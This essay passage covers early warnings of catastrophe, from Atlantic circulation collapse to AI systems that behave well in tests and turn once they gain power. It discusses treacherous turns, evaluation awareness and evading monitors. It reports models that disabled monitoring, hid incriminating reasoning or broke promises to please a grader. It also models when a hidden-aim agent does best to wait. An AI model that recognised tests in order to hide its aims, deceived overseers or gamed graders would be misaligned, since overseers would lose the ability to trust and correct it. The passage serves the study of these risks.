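There may be no fixed threshold whose crossing could be dated. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) and Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* report research suggesting that the speed of warming matters as well as the amount. If so, fast warming might make the circulation collapse at a temperature it would survive if the world warmed slowly. This is the case of the sideways-moving valley, for which the standard signals may not work.

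In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss what they agreed on about the Atlantic Ocean circulation. According to *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), they broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, and that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms. They disagreed about whether the circulation has weakened since 1850, and whether realistic emissions could push it over a threshold.

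The 2057 date therefore deserves little weight. But an unreliable warning is not evidence of safety, and estimates of how likely a collapse is should rest mainly on what people know about the ocean's physics, which leaves plenty of room for concern. Live Science's *Nations need to prepare now* describes an April 2026 study that projects the circulation will weaken by 43% to 59% by 2100, although other experts told the site that projections still vary widely. None of the models in the latest assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, shows an abrupt collapse this century, but *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the panel has less confidence in this finding than it used to.

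### Growth by doubling

Near a threshold, the danger is hard to see because the system's state barely changes. Something that grows exponentially is always getting bigger, but for a long time it is too small to do much harm.

Suppose that an epidemic doubles at regular intervals. Officials notice it when it reaches one level, and it does serious harm at a higher one. The number of doublings between the two is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so

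lead time = doubling time × log₂(harm level / detection level)

If the total number of cases in an epidemic doubles every 3 days, it grows from 1,000 to 64,000 in six doublings, or 18 days. If officials notice the epidemic at 1,000 cases and hospitals run out of beds at 64,000, those 18 days are the lead time. Half of the 64,000 cases arrive in the last three days.

Better detection adds little lead time. If officials double the sensitivity of their surveillance and notice the epidemic at 500 cases, they gain one doubling, or 3 days. To double the lead time to 36 days, they would have to notice it at about 16 cases. Doubling the number of hospital beds would also add only 3 days. But slowing the spread so that cases double every 6 days instead of every 3 would double the lead time.

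Old data shorten the lead time. If reports take a week to arrive, there are already about 5,000 cases when officials read that there are 1,000, and only 11 days remain before the hospitals fill. If restrictions take 10 days to have an effect, officials have one day to decide. Cases would still be at about a tenth of the level that fills the hospitals, so restrictions would look excessive to anyone who judged the danger by how crowded the wards were.

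Exponential growth is easier to recognise early than a hidden threshold, provided people look at the rate of growth. An official who sees 1,000 cases, then 2,000, then 4,000 within six days has good reason to expect 8,000. The main doubt is whether the growth will continue. Small clusters of cases sometimes die out on their own, so officials who react to 16 cases will have more false alarms than those who wait for 1,000.

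### Whether AI abilities appear abruptly

Steady progress can look like a jump if people count only complete successes. This was central to a dispute about AI in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) listed abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were nearly absent in small models and rose sharply in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer right only 3% of the time, but at 90% per digit it will succeed 59% of the time. Later work supports part of each view. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, even with gradual scoring,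 models do no better than chance until they reach a certain general skill at predicting text. But in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that giving smaller models extra training on a task can help predict when larger models will manage it without that training, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in test scores, but how surprising this is depends partly on what people chose to measure. There is less support for the idea that AI systems cross thresholds like the ball in the valley. Perrier (2025) applies that mathematics to AI in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, but only in a toy model without data.

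### Infections that spread before symptoms

Doctors usually discover an infection when someone falls ill, and by then the patient may already have passed it on. Fraser and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when this makes an outbreak impossible to stop by isolating the sick. Let R be the number of people that each infected person infects on average, and θ the share of those infections that happen before symptoms or without any. If doctors isolate every patient perfectly at the first symptom, each one still infects R × θ other people. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1, so isolation alone can work only if

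θ < 1/R

Each person with SARS infected about three others, so isolation could work if less than a third of infections happened before symptoms. Fraser and colleagues estimated that less than 11% did, so doctors could stop the outbreak even if isolation prevented only about three-quarters of the infections that would have followed the first symptoms. For influenza, they estimated that 30% to 50% of infections happen before symptoms. If each person with influenza infects two others, perfect isolation would reduce that number to between 0.6 and 1, which leaves little or no room for error. For HIV, the share was above 80%, so watching for symptoms could not have contained it.

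SARS killed a far larger share of the people it infected than influenza usually does, but it was easier to stop because its symptoms appeared early enough to give a usable warning. Fraser and colleagues recommended tracing patients' contacts early in any outbreak of a new disease to estimate θ, the proportion of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. Tracing also gives earlier warning, since it finds infected people who still feel well.

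Delay makes the growth problem worse. If infections double every three days and symptoms take six days to appear, an official who counts only people who have fallen ill will miss three quarters of the infections.

### Catastrophes that may already be under way

Some delays may last for decades. In *Catastrophes, Delays, and Learning*, Liski and Salanié (2020) modelled a decision-maker whose actions add to a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Some unknown level of the stock triggers a catastrophe, which occurs only after a random delay.

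Because of the delay, a decision-maker can't be sure that the levels they reached recently are safe, and how much they know depends on how fast they got there. Without the delay, a decision-maker who reached a new level unharmed would know that it was safe and could stay there.

Suppose a country raises the stock by one step a year, each step has a 1% chance of triggering a catastrophe, and any catastrophe arrives 30 years after the step that triggers it. If no catastrophe has happened yet, the steps from more than 30 years ago were safe, but the last 30 remain untested. The chance that at least one of them has already triggered a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If the country had instead taken one step every five years, only six steps would be untested and the chance would be about 6%, though no harm would have been seen in either case.

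Stopping doesn't make the country safe immediately. If it takes no more steps and the next 15 years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that one is on its way falls from 26% to 14%. The chance reaches zero only after 30 years without a catastrophe.

The Atlantic circulation may have a delay of this kind. tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, a Croatian news report, describes a 2026 study based on 21 computer simulations. The study's estimated chance that a collapse is already unavoidable is 10% even if the world's emissions had peaked in 2025, and 23% in a more realistic scenario. In the simulations, the full collapse came an average of 84 years after the critical point, and the earliest collapse came in about 2060. Jonathan Baker of Britain's Met Office called the study valuable but warned that its model has limitations and that researchers need to compare several models.

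If the simulations are right, the circulation will still be running in the 2040s whether or not it has passed the critical point. Its survival until then will have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't reassure anyone, but measurements of its strength might still be informative.

A delay of 84 years is long enough to build sea walls and change what farmers grow, but if collapse is unavoidable after the critical point, the delay can't be used to prevent it. According to Lohmann's 2026 paper, however, a system that has passed a threshold can stay near its old state for a long and unpredictable time, and may still return to it if conditions improve during that time.

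Mother Jones' *Experts war-gamed the collapse of a key Atlantic current* (2026) describes exercises held in September and October 2026, in which 100 experts from European institutions rehearsed a crisis in the Atlantic circulation. The organisers did not tell them whether the circulation had passed its tipping point. By the last round, the participants were trying to prevent the collapse while also planning how to live with it in case they were too late.

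## The King Lear problem: good behaviour that may depend on lacking power

Unlike a geological fault or an ocean current, a person or an AI system may behave differently when watched. Anyone who judges an agent by its record therefore needs to know whether the agent knew it was being watched, and what the observers could do to it.

In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, an old king asks his three daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. The two who flatter him receive all of it, and they turn on him once he has given up his power.

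In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named the King Lear problem after this scene.

### A test that nobody can safely run

While developers build and test an AI system, they decide whether to modify it, shut it down or release it. In Karnofsky's comparison, they are Lear before he gives up the throne. Later, many copies of the system may be working throughout the economy with little supervision, and they may get a chance to take control so completely that people never make decisions about them again. Developers most need to know what the copies would do given that chance.

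Karnofsky argues that an AI system's good behaviour in tests tells developers little about how it would behave once it had more power. Suppose a system has an ambitious aim that its developers did not intend, or acts to avoid being shut down. If it can reason about its situation, it may conclude that its best option is to behave helpfully and safely in every test. Once it could permanently disempower people, the same aim would give it a reason to stop behaving that way. A system that really is helpful would pass the same tests, so the results would not distinguish between the two.

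Developers can directly observe what a system does when it can take over only by giving it a real chance to do so. If it did take over, they would find out too late to act on what they learned. They can stage a fake opportunity instead, but this test is informative only if the system believes the opportunity is real.

In machine learning, distributional shift is a systematic difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets afterwards. It causes many ordinary faults. Karnofsky considers the King Lear problem arguably the most inconvenient kind of shift, because the system's behaviour would change just when, and because, it became able to defeat humanity.

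Words such as "aim" and "believe" can be shorthand here. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that the concern applies to any system that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, whether or not it is conscious or has real desires.

### Misconduct now and misconduct later

Karnofsky distinguishes the King Lear problem from what he calls the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean, while officials disqualified many of his competitors for doping. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used drugs during his career and run a very sophisticated operation to hide it.

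Developers could face a similar problem if they changed their training methods and then noticed fewer deceptions. The system might have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it.

Armstrong was breaking the rules all along, so investigators had something to find. Lear's daughters may have done nothing wrong before he stepped down. If he had hired an investigator to follow them for a year before that, the investigator might have accurately reported no wrongdoing.

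Progress on deception might still help with the King Lear problem. Karnofsky suggests that if developers could be sure a system never deceived them, they could ask it whether it would disempower people given the chance. That would work only if the system could predict its own behaviour, which people in a similar position often can't do.

The treacherous turn is an older idea. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, introduces it with a story. For years, machines become safer as they get smarter. Self-driving cars crash less as their software improves, military robots cause less accidental damage, and people who predicted disaster look foolish. Then researchers build a much more general AI system and test it in isolation. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, and once it is strong enough,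 it strikes without warning.

The King Lear problem is the difficulty of finding out beforehand whether a treacherous turn will happen. Developers would face this problem even if their system were completely trustworthy, because they couldn't tell that it was.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that critically examined Bostrom's book, describes the treacherous turn as meant to answer an obvious criticism of his case for doom. The idea does make his case harder to refute, since good behaviour in tests no longer counts for much against it. But evidence that a particular system is treacherous has to come from somewhere else, such as how its developers trained it.

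Bostrom also warns against looking for only one pattern. An AI system might not try to survive if it expected its developers to replace it with one with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it drew the wrong lesson and trusted the next system more.

### The cars that recognised a test

Karnofsky gives the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a real example of the King Lear problem. Carmakers in the United States must show that their cars meet limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks. Testers put the car on rollers and run it through a fixed pattern of speeds. One American pattern lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles.

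In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues explain that the conditions for emissions tests are standardised and public so that independent testers can apply them fairly. This also allowed Volkswagen's software to recognise a test from clues such as the time and distance travelled. If the readings matched a test, the software kept the emission controls fully on. Otherwise it turned some of them down to improve performance.

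The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008 had the software, and that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Carmakers also have to test cars after selling them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither programme showed a problem. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because compliant cars and cars with the software would both have passed.

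The people who exposed the cheating had set out to show that diesel cars could be clean. Some European diesels had passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, wanted to use cars built for the stricter American limits to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It requested the work in November 2012, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University that did it.

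The centre tested three diesel cars in the spring of 2013. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the researchers drove them on Californian roads with portable measuring equipment and also tested two of them in the state's laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxide and the other 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, met the standard, so Volkswagen could not plausibly claim that no diesel could.

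The researchers submitted their final report in May 2014, but the truth took more than a year to come out. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and in December announced a voluntary recall to fix it. American regulators kept investigating and demanded an explanation, and on 3 September 2015 the company's engineers admitted what they had done. Later that month the EPA told carmakers that it might require extra tests to look for similar devices.

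Karnofsky, who says he doesn't know the case well, guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen through independent road tests and because they could understand the defeat device. He was right about the road tests. Understanding the software seems to have mattered less at first, since the company confessed before Contag and colleagues published their analysis. They examined 926 versions of the engine software and found a possible defeat device in 406 of them, so inspecting the code could well catch the next case.

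He doubts that either remedy would work as well for AI. Anyone can drive a car on a real road and measure its exhaust, but developers shouldn't give an AI system a real opportunity to take over the world. And people can read engine software line by line, while the inner workings of modern AI systems are much harder to interpret.

The Volkswagen cheating was also easier to detect because the cars polluted on almost every ordinary trip, so anyone who measured them outside a laboratory could find evidence. An AI system waiting for a rare opportunity might behave well in ordinary use as well as in tests. Kovařík and colleagues give a closer comparison: some HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a software update. The company had programmed the change to begin several months after the update, which made people less likely to detect it.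 Until then, a customer could have printed every day without seeing any sign of the change.

### A change of conduct without pretence

Gaining power can change how an agent behaves, even if its aims stay the same and it never lied about them. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains that a weak agent may cooperate and trade with others because that is the best way to get what it wants. Past some level of power, it can get more by force.

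In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI system's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions well, makes money and has a delightful personality. As it becomes more capable, it does all this better. Eventually it realises that it could meet its goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Until then it had nothing to hide, but now it might hide this idea if it weren't yet strong enough to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

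Karnofsky ends his essay with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that covers both kinds of agent. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it and act as a parent, using only interviews and work trials the child invents. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and others want to steal the money. All may do equally well in the trials. Those who want to please may have no secret plan, but they could still ruin the child, for example by agreeing to everything.

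A perfect lie detector would therefore not be enough for developers. If they asked Bostrom's system early on whether it would ever harm its sponsor, it could truthfully answer that it had no such plan. But an agent that isn't hiding anything has no reason to avoid revealing itself early. If it tends to exploit people whenever it can, it may well do so as soon as it has a little power over something unimportant.

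### Why a hidden opponent would wait

An agent with a secret aim will often do best to let small opportunities pass. For example, a spymaster can use a double agent, whom the enemy wrongly trusts, to feed the enemy a damaging lie, but the enemy may then realise whom the agent really works for. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, noticed that cracked codes and new weapons raise the same question of whether to use them now or save them for something more important.

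Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, illustrate a later version of the model with a die. The number rolled in each period gives the stakes, meaning how much the spymaster would gain by using the agent in that period. Nobody knows the future rolls. The spymaster chooses a minimum roll and uses the agent whenever the die reaches it. The value of having the agent is then

V = Pr × G / [(1 − wP) + Pr × w × (P − S)]

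where

- V is the total gain the spymaster can expect from the agent, counting later gains for less than immediate ones;
- Pr is the chance that a roll reaches the minimum;
- G is the average gain on the rolls that do;
- w is how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now;
- P, the agent's persistence, is the chance that he is still usable in the next period if the spymaster doesn't use him now;
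- S, his stealth, is the chance that he is still usable if the spymaster does.

The formula comes from adding up what can happen in one period. With probability Pr the spymaster uses the agent, gains G on average, and keeps an agent worth wSV. Otherwise the spymaster gains nothing yet and keeps an agent worth wPV. So

V = Pr × (G + wSV) + (1 − Pr) × wPV

and solving this for V gives the formula above.

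Suppose that w is 0.9, that the enemy never discovers an unused agent (P = 1), and that using him always exposes him (S = 0). If the roll of a die sets the stakes from 1 to 6, the best policy is to act on a 5 or a 6. Pr is then 1/3 and G is 5.5, so the agent is worth about 4.58. Acting on a 4 as well gives 4.55, waiting for a 6 gives 4.0, and acting on the first roll, whatever it is, gives 3.5.

Waiting is more valuable when a few opportunities are far larger than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the spymaster should wait for the 32. This policy is worth 21.3, compared with 20.0 for acting on either of the top two faces and 10.5 for acting at once. The spymaster should not use the agent on a 16, because keeping the agent for the next period is worth 0.9 × 21.3, or about 19.2.

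A spymaster who follows this policy waits six rolls on average, and about one time in six he is still waiting after ten. The enemy sees an agent pass up a prize of 16, half the most he could ever win, and might reasonably take that as a sign of loyalty. For an AI system with a hidden aim, control of the world would be worth far more than anything it could gain by cheating on a test, so the same reasoning would favour a long wait.

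The formula also shows when a hidden opponent would act early. If an unused agent has only a 50% chance of remaining usable in each period, the spymaster should act on an 8 or more instead of waiting for the 32. Caring less about the future has the same effect, and in this example halving w instead of P gives the same policy. If using the agent is no riskier than leaving him idle, the spymaster should use him every time. If the stakes never vary, he gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod noted in 1979 that treaty writers can sometimes exploit this by dividing a troop withdrawal into stages of similar importance, so that neither side ever gains much from a sudden breach.

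An AI system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon is like an agent with low persistence. If it has a hidden aim that retraining would remove, it has a reason to act even when its chances of success are poor, which could give people an early warning. It would not have this reason if it expected its successor to share its goals, as in Bostrom's case.

Axelrod also suggested that leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. The double agent shows how this could happen, because the enemy has seen him only on occasions when the spymaster preferred to keep him honest.

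### Cashing in a reputation

In the die game, the enemy's trust stays the same however long the agent behaves well. In practice, good behaviour tends to increase trust, and more trust creates larger opportunities. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate information or useful services. In some situations, they later benefit from exploiting that reputation.

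For example, a swindler might borrow £100 and repay it with interest, then do the same with £1,000, and finally disappear with £10,000. The early repayments did benefit the lender, but the lender was wrong to treat them as evidence that the swindler would repay a loan large enough to be worth stealing.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, worked out how fast suspicion should fall when the other side may be waiting for the right moment. They open with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who could read an opponent's serve. He ignored what he knew for most of the match so that the opponent wouldn't notice, and used it on points that could decide the result.

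In their model, a target takes part in repeated contests with a spy who may be able to see its moves. The target can disguise its moves, but doing so lowers its payoff. A spy who can see the moves can either act on what it learns, which reveals that it can see them, or act as if it can't. If the spy were certain to hold back, the target would stop disguising its moves, and the spy should then act on them at once. So a spy who can see the moves acts on them with some probability in each round.

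Each quiet round is therefore evidence that nobody is spying. Suppose that disguising a move reduces the target's payoff by a tenth of the most it can lose to the spy in a round, and that the target starts with a 50% credence that the spy can see its moves. After one quiet round, its credence should be at most 44%. Within six quiet rounds it falls below 10%, and the target stops disguising its moves. But until then, the chance that a spy will strike in the next round never drops below 10%. The target rightly grows less suspicious, but the immediate danger hardly falls, because a spy who has waited this long has more to gain by striking.

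The target eventually learns whether there is a spy. Once the target is completely open, a spy who can see its moves will certainly strike, so one more quiet round proves that there is no such spy. This holds only if every round offers a similar prize. If the spy were waiting for one enormous prize that had not yet come up, as in Karnofsky's case, the rounds could stay quiet until then without proving anything.

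### What a thousand passed tests show

Kovařík and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI testing by imagining a company whose new AI coding assistant may be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned assistant has the goal of writing code with security holes once people are using it, while an aligned one always writes secure code. The company initially considers the two equally likely. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it passes them all. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

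Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the situation. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned therefore fall from 50:50 to less than 1 in 20,000, which would satisfy most people.

But if the assistant can recognise every test, it will behave perfectly until the company releases it. Both kinds of assistant are then equally likely to pass, so the odds remain 50:50 however many tests the company runs.

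Kovařík and colleagues also consider intermediate cases, including one in which the tests look exactly like real use, so the assistant has to misbehave at the same rate in both. A higher rate would do more damage after release but make release less likely. If the assistant gains nothing from a release in which it behaves well, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if released, produces about ten pieces of insecure code. After a clean result, the company should still think there is a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned, because a misaligned one would have chosen its rate to suit the number of tests. The tests do limit the damage, however. With 2,000 tests, the chance of passing would still be 37%, but the assistant would then produce only about five pieces of insecure code.

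This result depends on what the assistant wants. If it values each well-behaved use at more than about a thousandth of what it gains from a piece of insecure code, its best policy is never to misbehave.

In another case, the assistant usually can't tell whether it is being tested or used for real, but it occasionally sees proof that the use is real. Suppose that 1% of real uses contain such proof, and that nothing in a test reveals that it is a test. The assistant does best by behaving perfectly until it sees proof, so it will pass any number of tests and then write insecure code about 100 times in real use. Under these assumptions, waiting for proof is its best policy whenever more than about 1 in 1,000 real uses contain it.

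This case is probably the closest to the King Lear problem, because having real power may be the proof that the situation is not a test. Testers can imitate a customer's request fairly easily, but it would be much harder to fake a world in which people had lost control.

Suppose instead that the assistant has a 99.9% chance of recognising each test but never sees proof that a use is real. When an input shows no sign of being a test, the assistant can infer that it is probably real, so its best policy is to misbehave. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 tests catches it, in which case it will write insecure code in all 10,000 uses. Extra tests help here because each one is another chance for the assistant to mistake a test for real use.

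| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance it passes 1,000 tests | Credence in misalignment after a pass | Insecure outputs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Sees proof of real use 1% of the time | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Recognises 99.9% of tests | 37% | 27% | 10,000 |

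All these cases assume that the company notices all the insecure code the assistant writes during tests. If the assistant can write flaws too subtle for the testers to spot, it never needs to behave well. It can insert them both during the tests and afterwards, and no number of tests will reveal them.

Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as illustrations and warn against taking them too literally. If tests are indistinguishable from real use, a large enough set of them could make the damage as small as testers like. This no longer holds if the system has even one reliable clue for telling tests from real use, or if there is even one kind of harm that testers can't see. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems recognise tests, and some systems already do (the next section covers the evidence).

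### How much the argument assumes

A system that waits for power must have a bad aim, keep it while its developers retrain it, understand that it lacks power, and expect a better opportunity later. It must also avoid giving itself away. If a system with a hidden aim slipped just once in 1,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain about 1,000 slips. Someone would still have to notice them and recognise what they meant, but a long, closely watched record without slips would then be good evidence against a hidden aim. People who doubt that AI systems have stable aims or plan far ahead can therefore reasonably think this scenario unlikely.

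Some would set the matter aside until there is more evidence that the danger is near. Kovařík and colleagues think some research is justified now, because people might not detect strategic behaviour when it first occurs and solutions may take a long time to develop. Others expect that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or to read a system's intentions from its inner workings. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as speculation about future methods on future systems, and say the best response is to develop the methods and find out. They are also unconvinced by the opposite view, that tests are bound to fail on very intelligent systems and so only create false confidence.

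Behaviour that depends on a test can arise without any planning. In one experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve, the researchers wanted to avoid fast copying, so they measured the rate of copying in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Similarly, farmers pulled out the weeds that looked least like their crops, and over many generations some weeds came to resemble the crops closely.

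These examples answer only part of the objection. They show that selecting for good results in a test can produce something that does well only in that test, and AI training also selects for good results. But nothing in the digital organisms' history selected for seizing control when a rare opportunity came. A program that waits for power, rather than just behaving differently in tests, still seems to require some planning or a general tendency that leads to different behaviour once it has more options.

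### Trouble that isn't lying in wait

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, read a draft of Karnofsky's essay and thought it missed an important difficulty. He agreed that the King Lear problem is real, but he expects that an AI system could become dangerous simply by growing more capable, even if it had never been waiting for a chance to misbehave.

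He asks the reader to imagine trying to stop an AI system from discovering that the Earth is round. At first this is easy, because developers can feed it false claims that the Earth is flat. But as the system keeps learning, it picks up some geometry, some facts about shadows and the positions of two Egyptian cities. By comparing the shadows in those cities, it can work out that the Earth is round, and even how large it is, as the Greek scholar Eratosthenes did. If the developers block this route, the system may find another, because true facts are connected in many ways.

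Soares thinks the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, like the roundness of the Earth, because deceiving people can sometimes help a system reach its goals. Developers can train the system to avoid every form of deception they think of, but as it learns new ways of looking at a problem, it may come across the same advantage in a form the training didn't cover.

His other example is Paul Tibbets, the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Soares supposes that Tibbets's mother taught him not to hurt people, and that someone who saw the boy nursing an injured sparrow concluded that he would never kill anyone. The boy's kindness would have been sincere, but he would have had no idea that he might one day be in a situation where he thought it right to drop the bomb.

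If Soares is right, developers who look for signs of concealment before the system makes the discovery will find none, because it has nothing to conceal yet. The earlier changes will be things like better geometry, which developers want and which also appear in systems that never become dangerous. The dangerous combination can then form suddenly, even if each part developed gradually.

It is less clear that training has to fail in the way he describes. Many people who learn as children not to lie recognise new kinds of lie as adults and avoid them, because they understand what is wrong with lying. An AI system might learn a general principle too. Its developers would find it hard to tell whether it had by testing it on cases they thought of, since a system that had learned only how to behave in those cases would act the same way.

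Soares expects that people will be able to produce laboratory examples of a system learning a method in one field and using it to discover facts in another, so he thinks people can see this kind of trouble coming. He worries that the ability to find unexpected truths and advantages also makes the system useful, so developers can't remove it without giving up much of what they built the system to do.

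## What AI systems have shown so far, and whether it counts as warning

Developers can't safely give an AI system real power just to see what it does. But they can check whether it behaves differently when smaller things change, such as whether it seems to be in a test or what it believes will earn a good score. If its behaviour stayed the same, that would be some reason to expect the same behaviour when it has more power. In several recent experiments, the systems' behaviour changed a great deal.

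### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model where each record came from. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the researchers picked, for each model, up to five questions that best brought out its ability.

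Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

A system with a hidden aim would not need a perfect score at telling tests from real use, because it could hold back unless a situation looked very unlike a test. Suppose that a model rates how much each situation looks like real use, and that its ratings for tests and for real use form two bell curves of equal width. With a score of 0.76, it could misbehave in about 2% of real uses while misbehaving in only 1 test in 1,000. With a score of 0.89, it could misbehave in about 9% of real uses with the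 same rate of misbehaviour in tests.

Li and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their measurement. The scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted. A model could also conceal what it recognises. The records of real use came from public sources and may differ from the companies' private traffic. The writing style of the AI system in a record also affected the ratings, and all the judges tended to rate sessions with Claude models as more like real use.

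Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

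*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra. Models' written reasoning may not reveal all of this awareness. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

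A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have done anyway. Researchers can check whether recognition changes its behaviour by trying to suppress that recognition. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes. The company identified patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, and weakened them during safety tests. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

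Even so, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles rather than making it want to fool anyone. That would be less sinister than a King Lear problem, but a developer who relied on the test results would still expect better behaviour than customers would get.

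To make its tests more like real use, OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next step in 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the two models were equally prone to such misbehaviour, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

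Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could. OpenAI also found that when Astra misbehaved, it was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, which the monitor relied on.

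### Siding with the grader

Much of the training of modern AI models uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to aim for what its developers intend, or it might learn to aim for a high score from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model's behavior.

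*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers did not tell the model directly what the grader wanted, because it might have taken that as a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

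| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. The right-hand column is worrying for a different reason, which is that it could mislead a tester. Someone who saw only the cases where the model believed that honesty scores well would find that broken promises had dropped from 24% to 9% between the two versions, and might conclude that training had made the model more honest.

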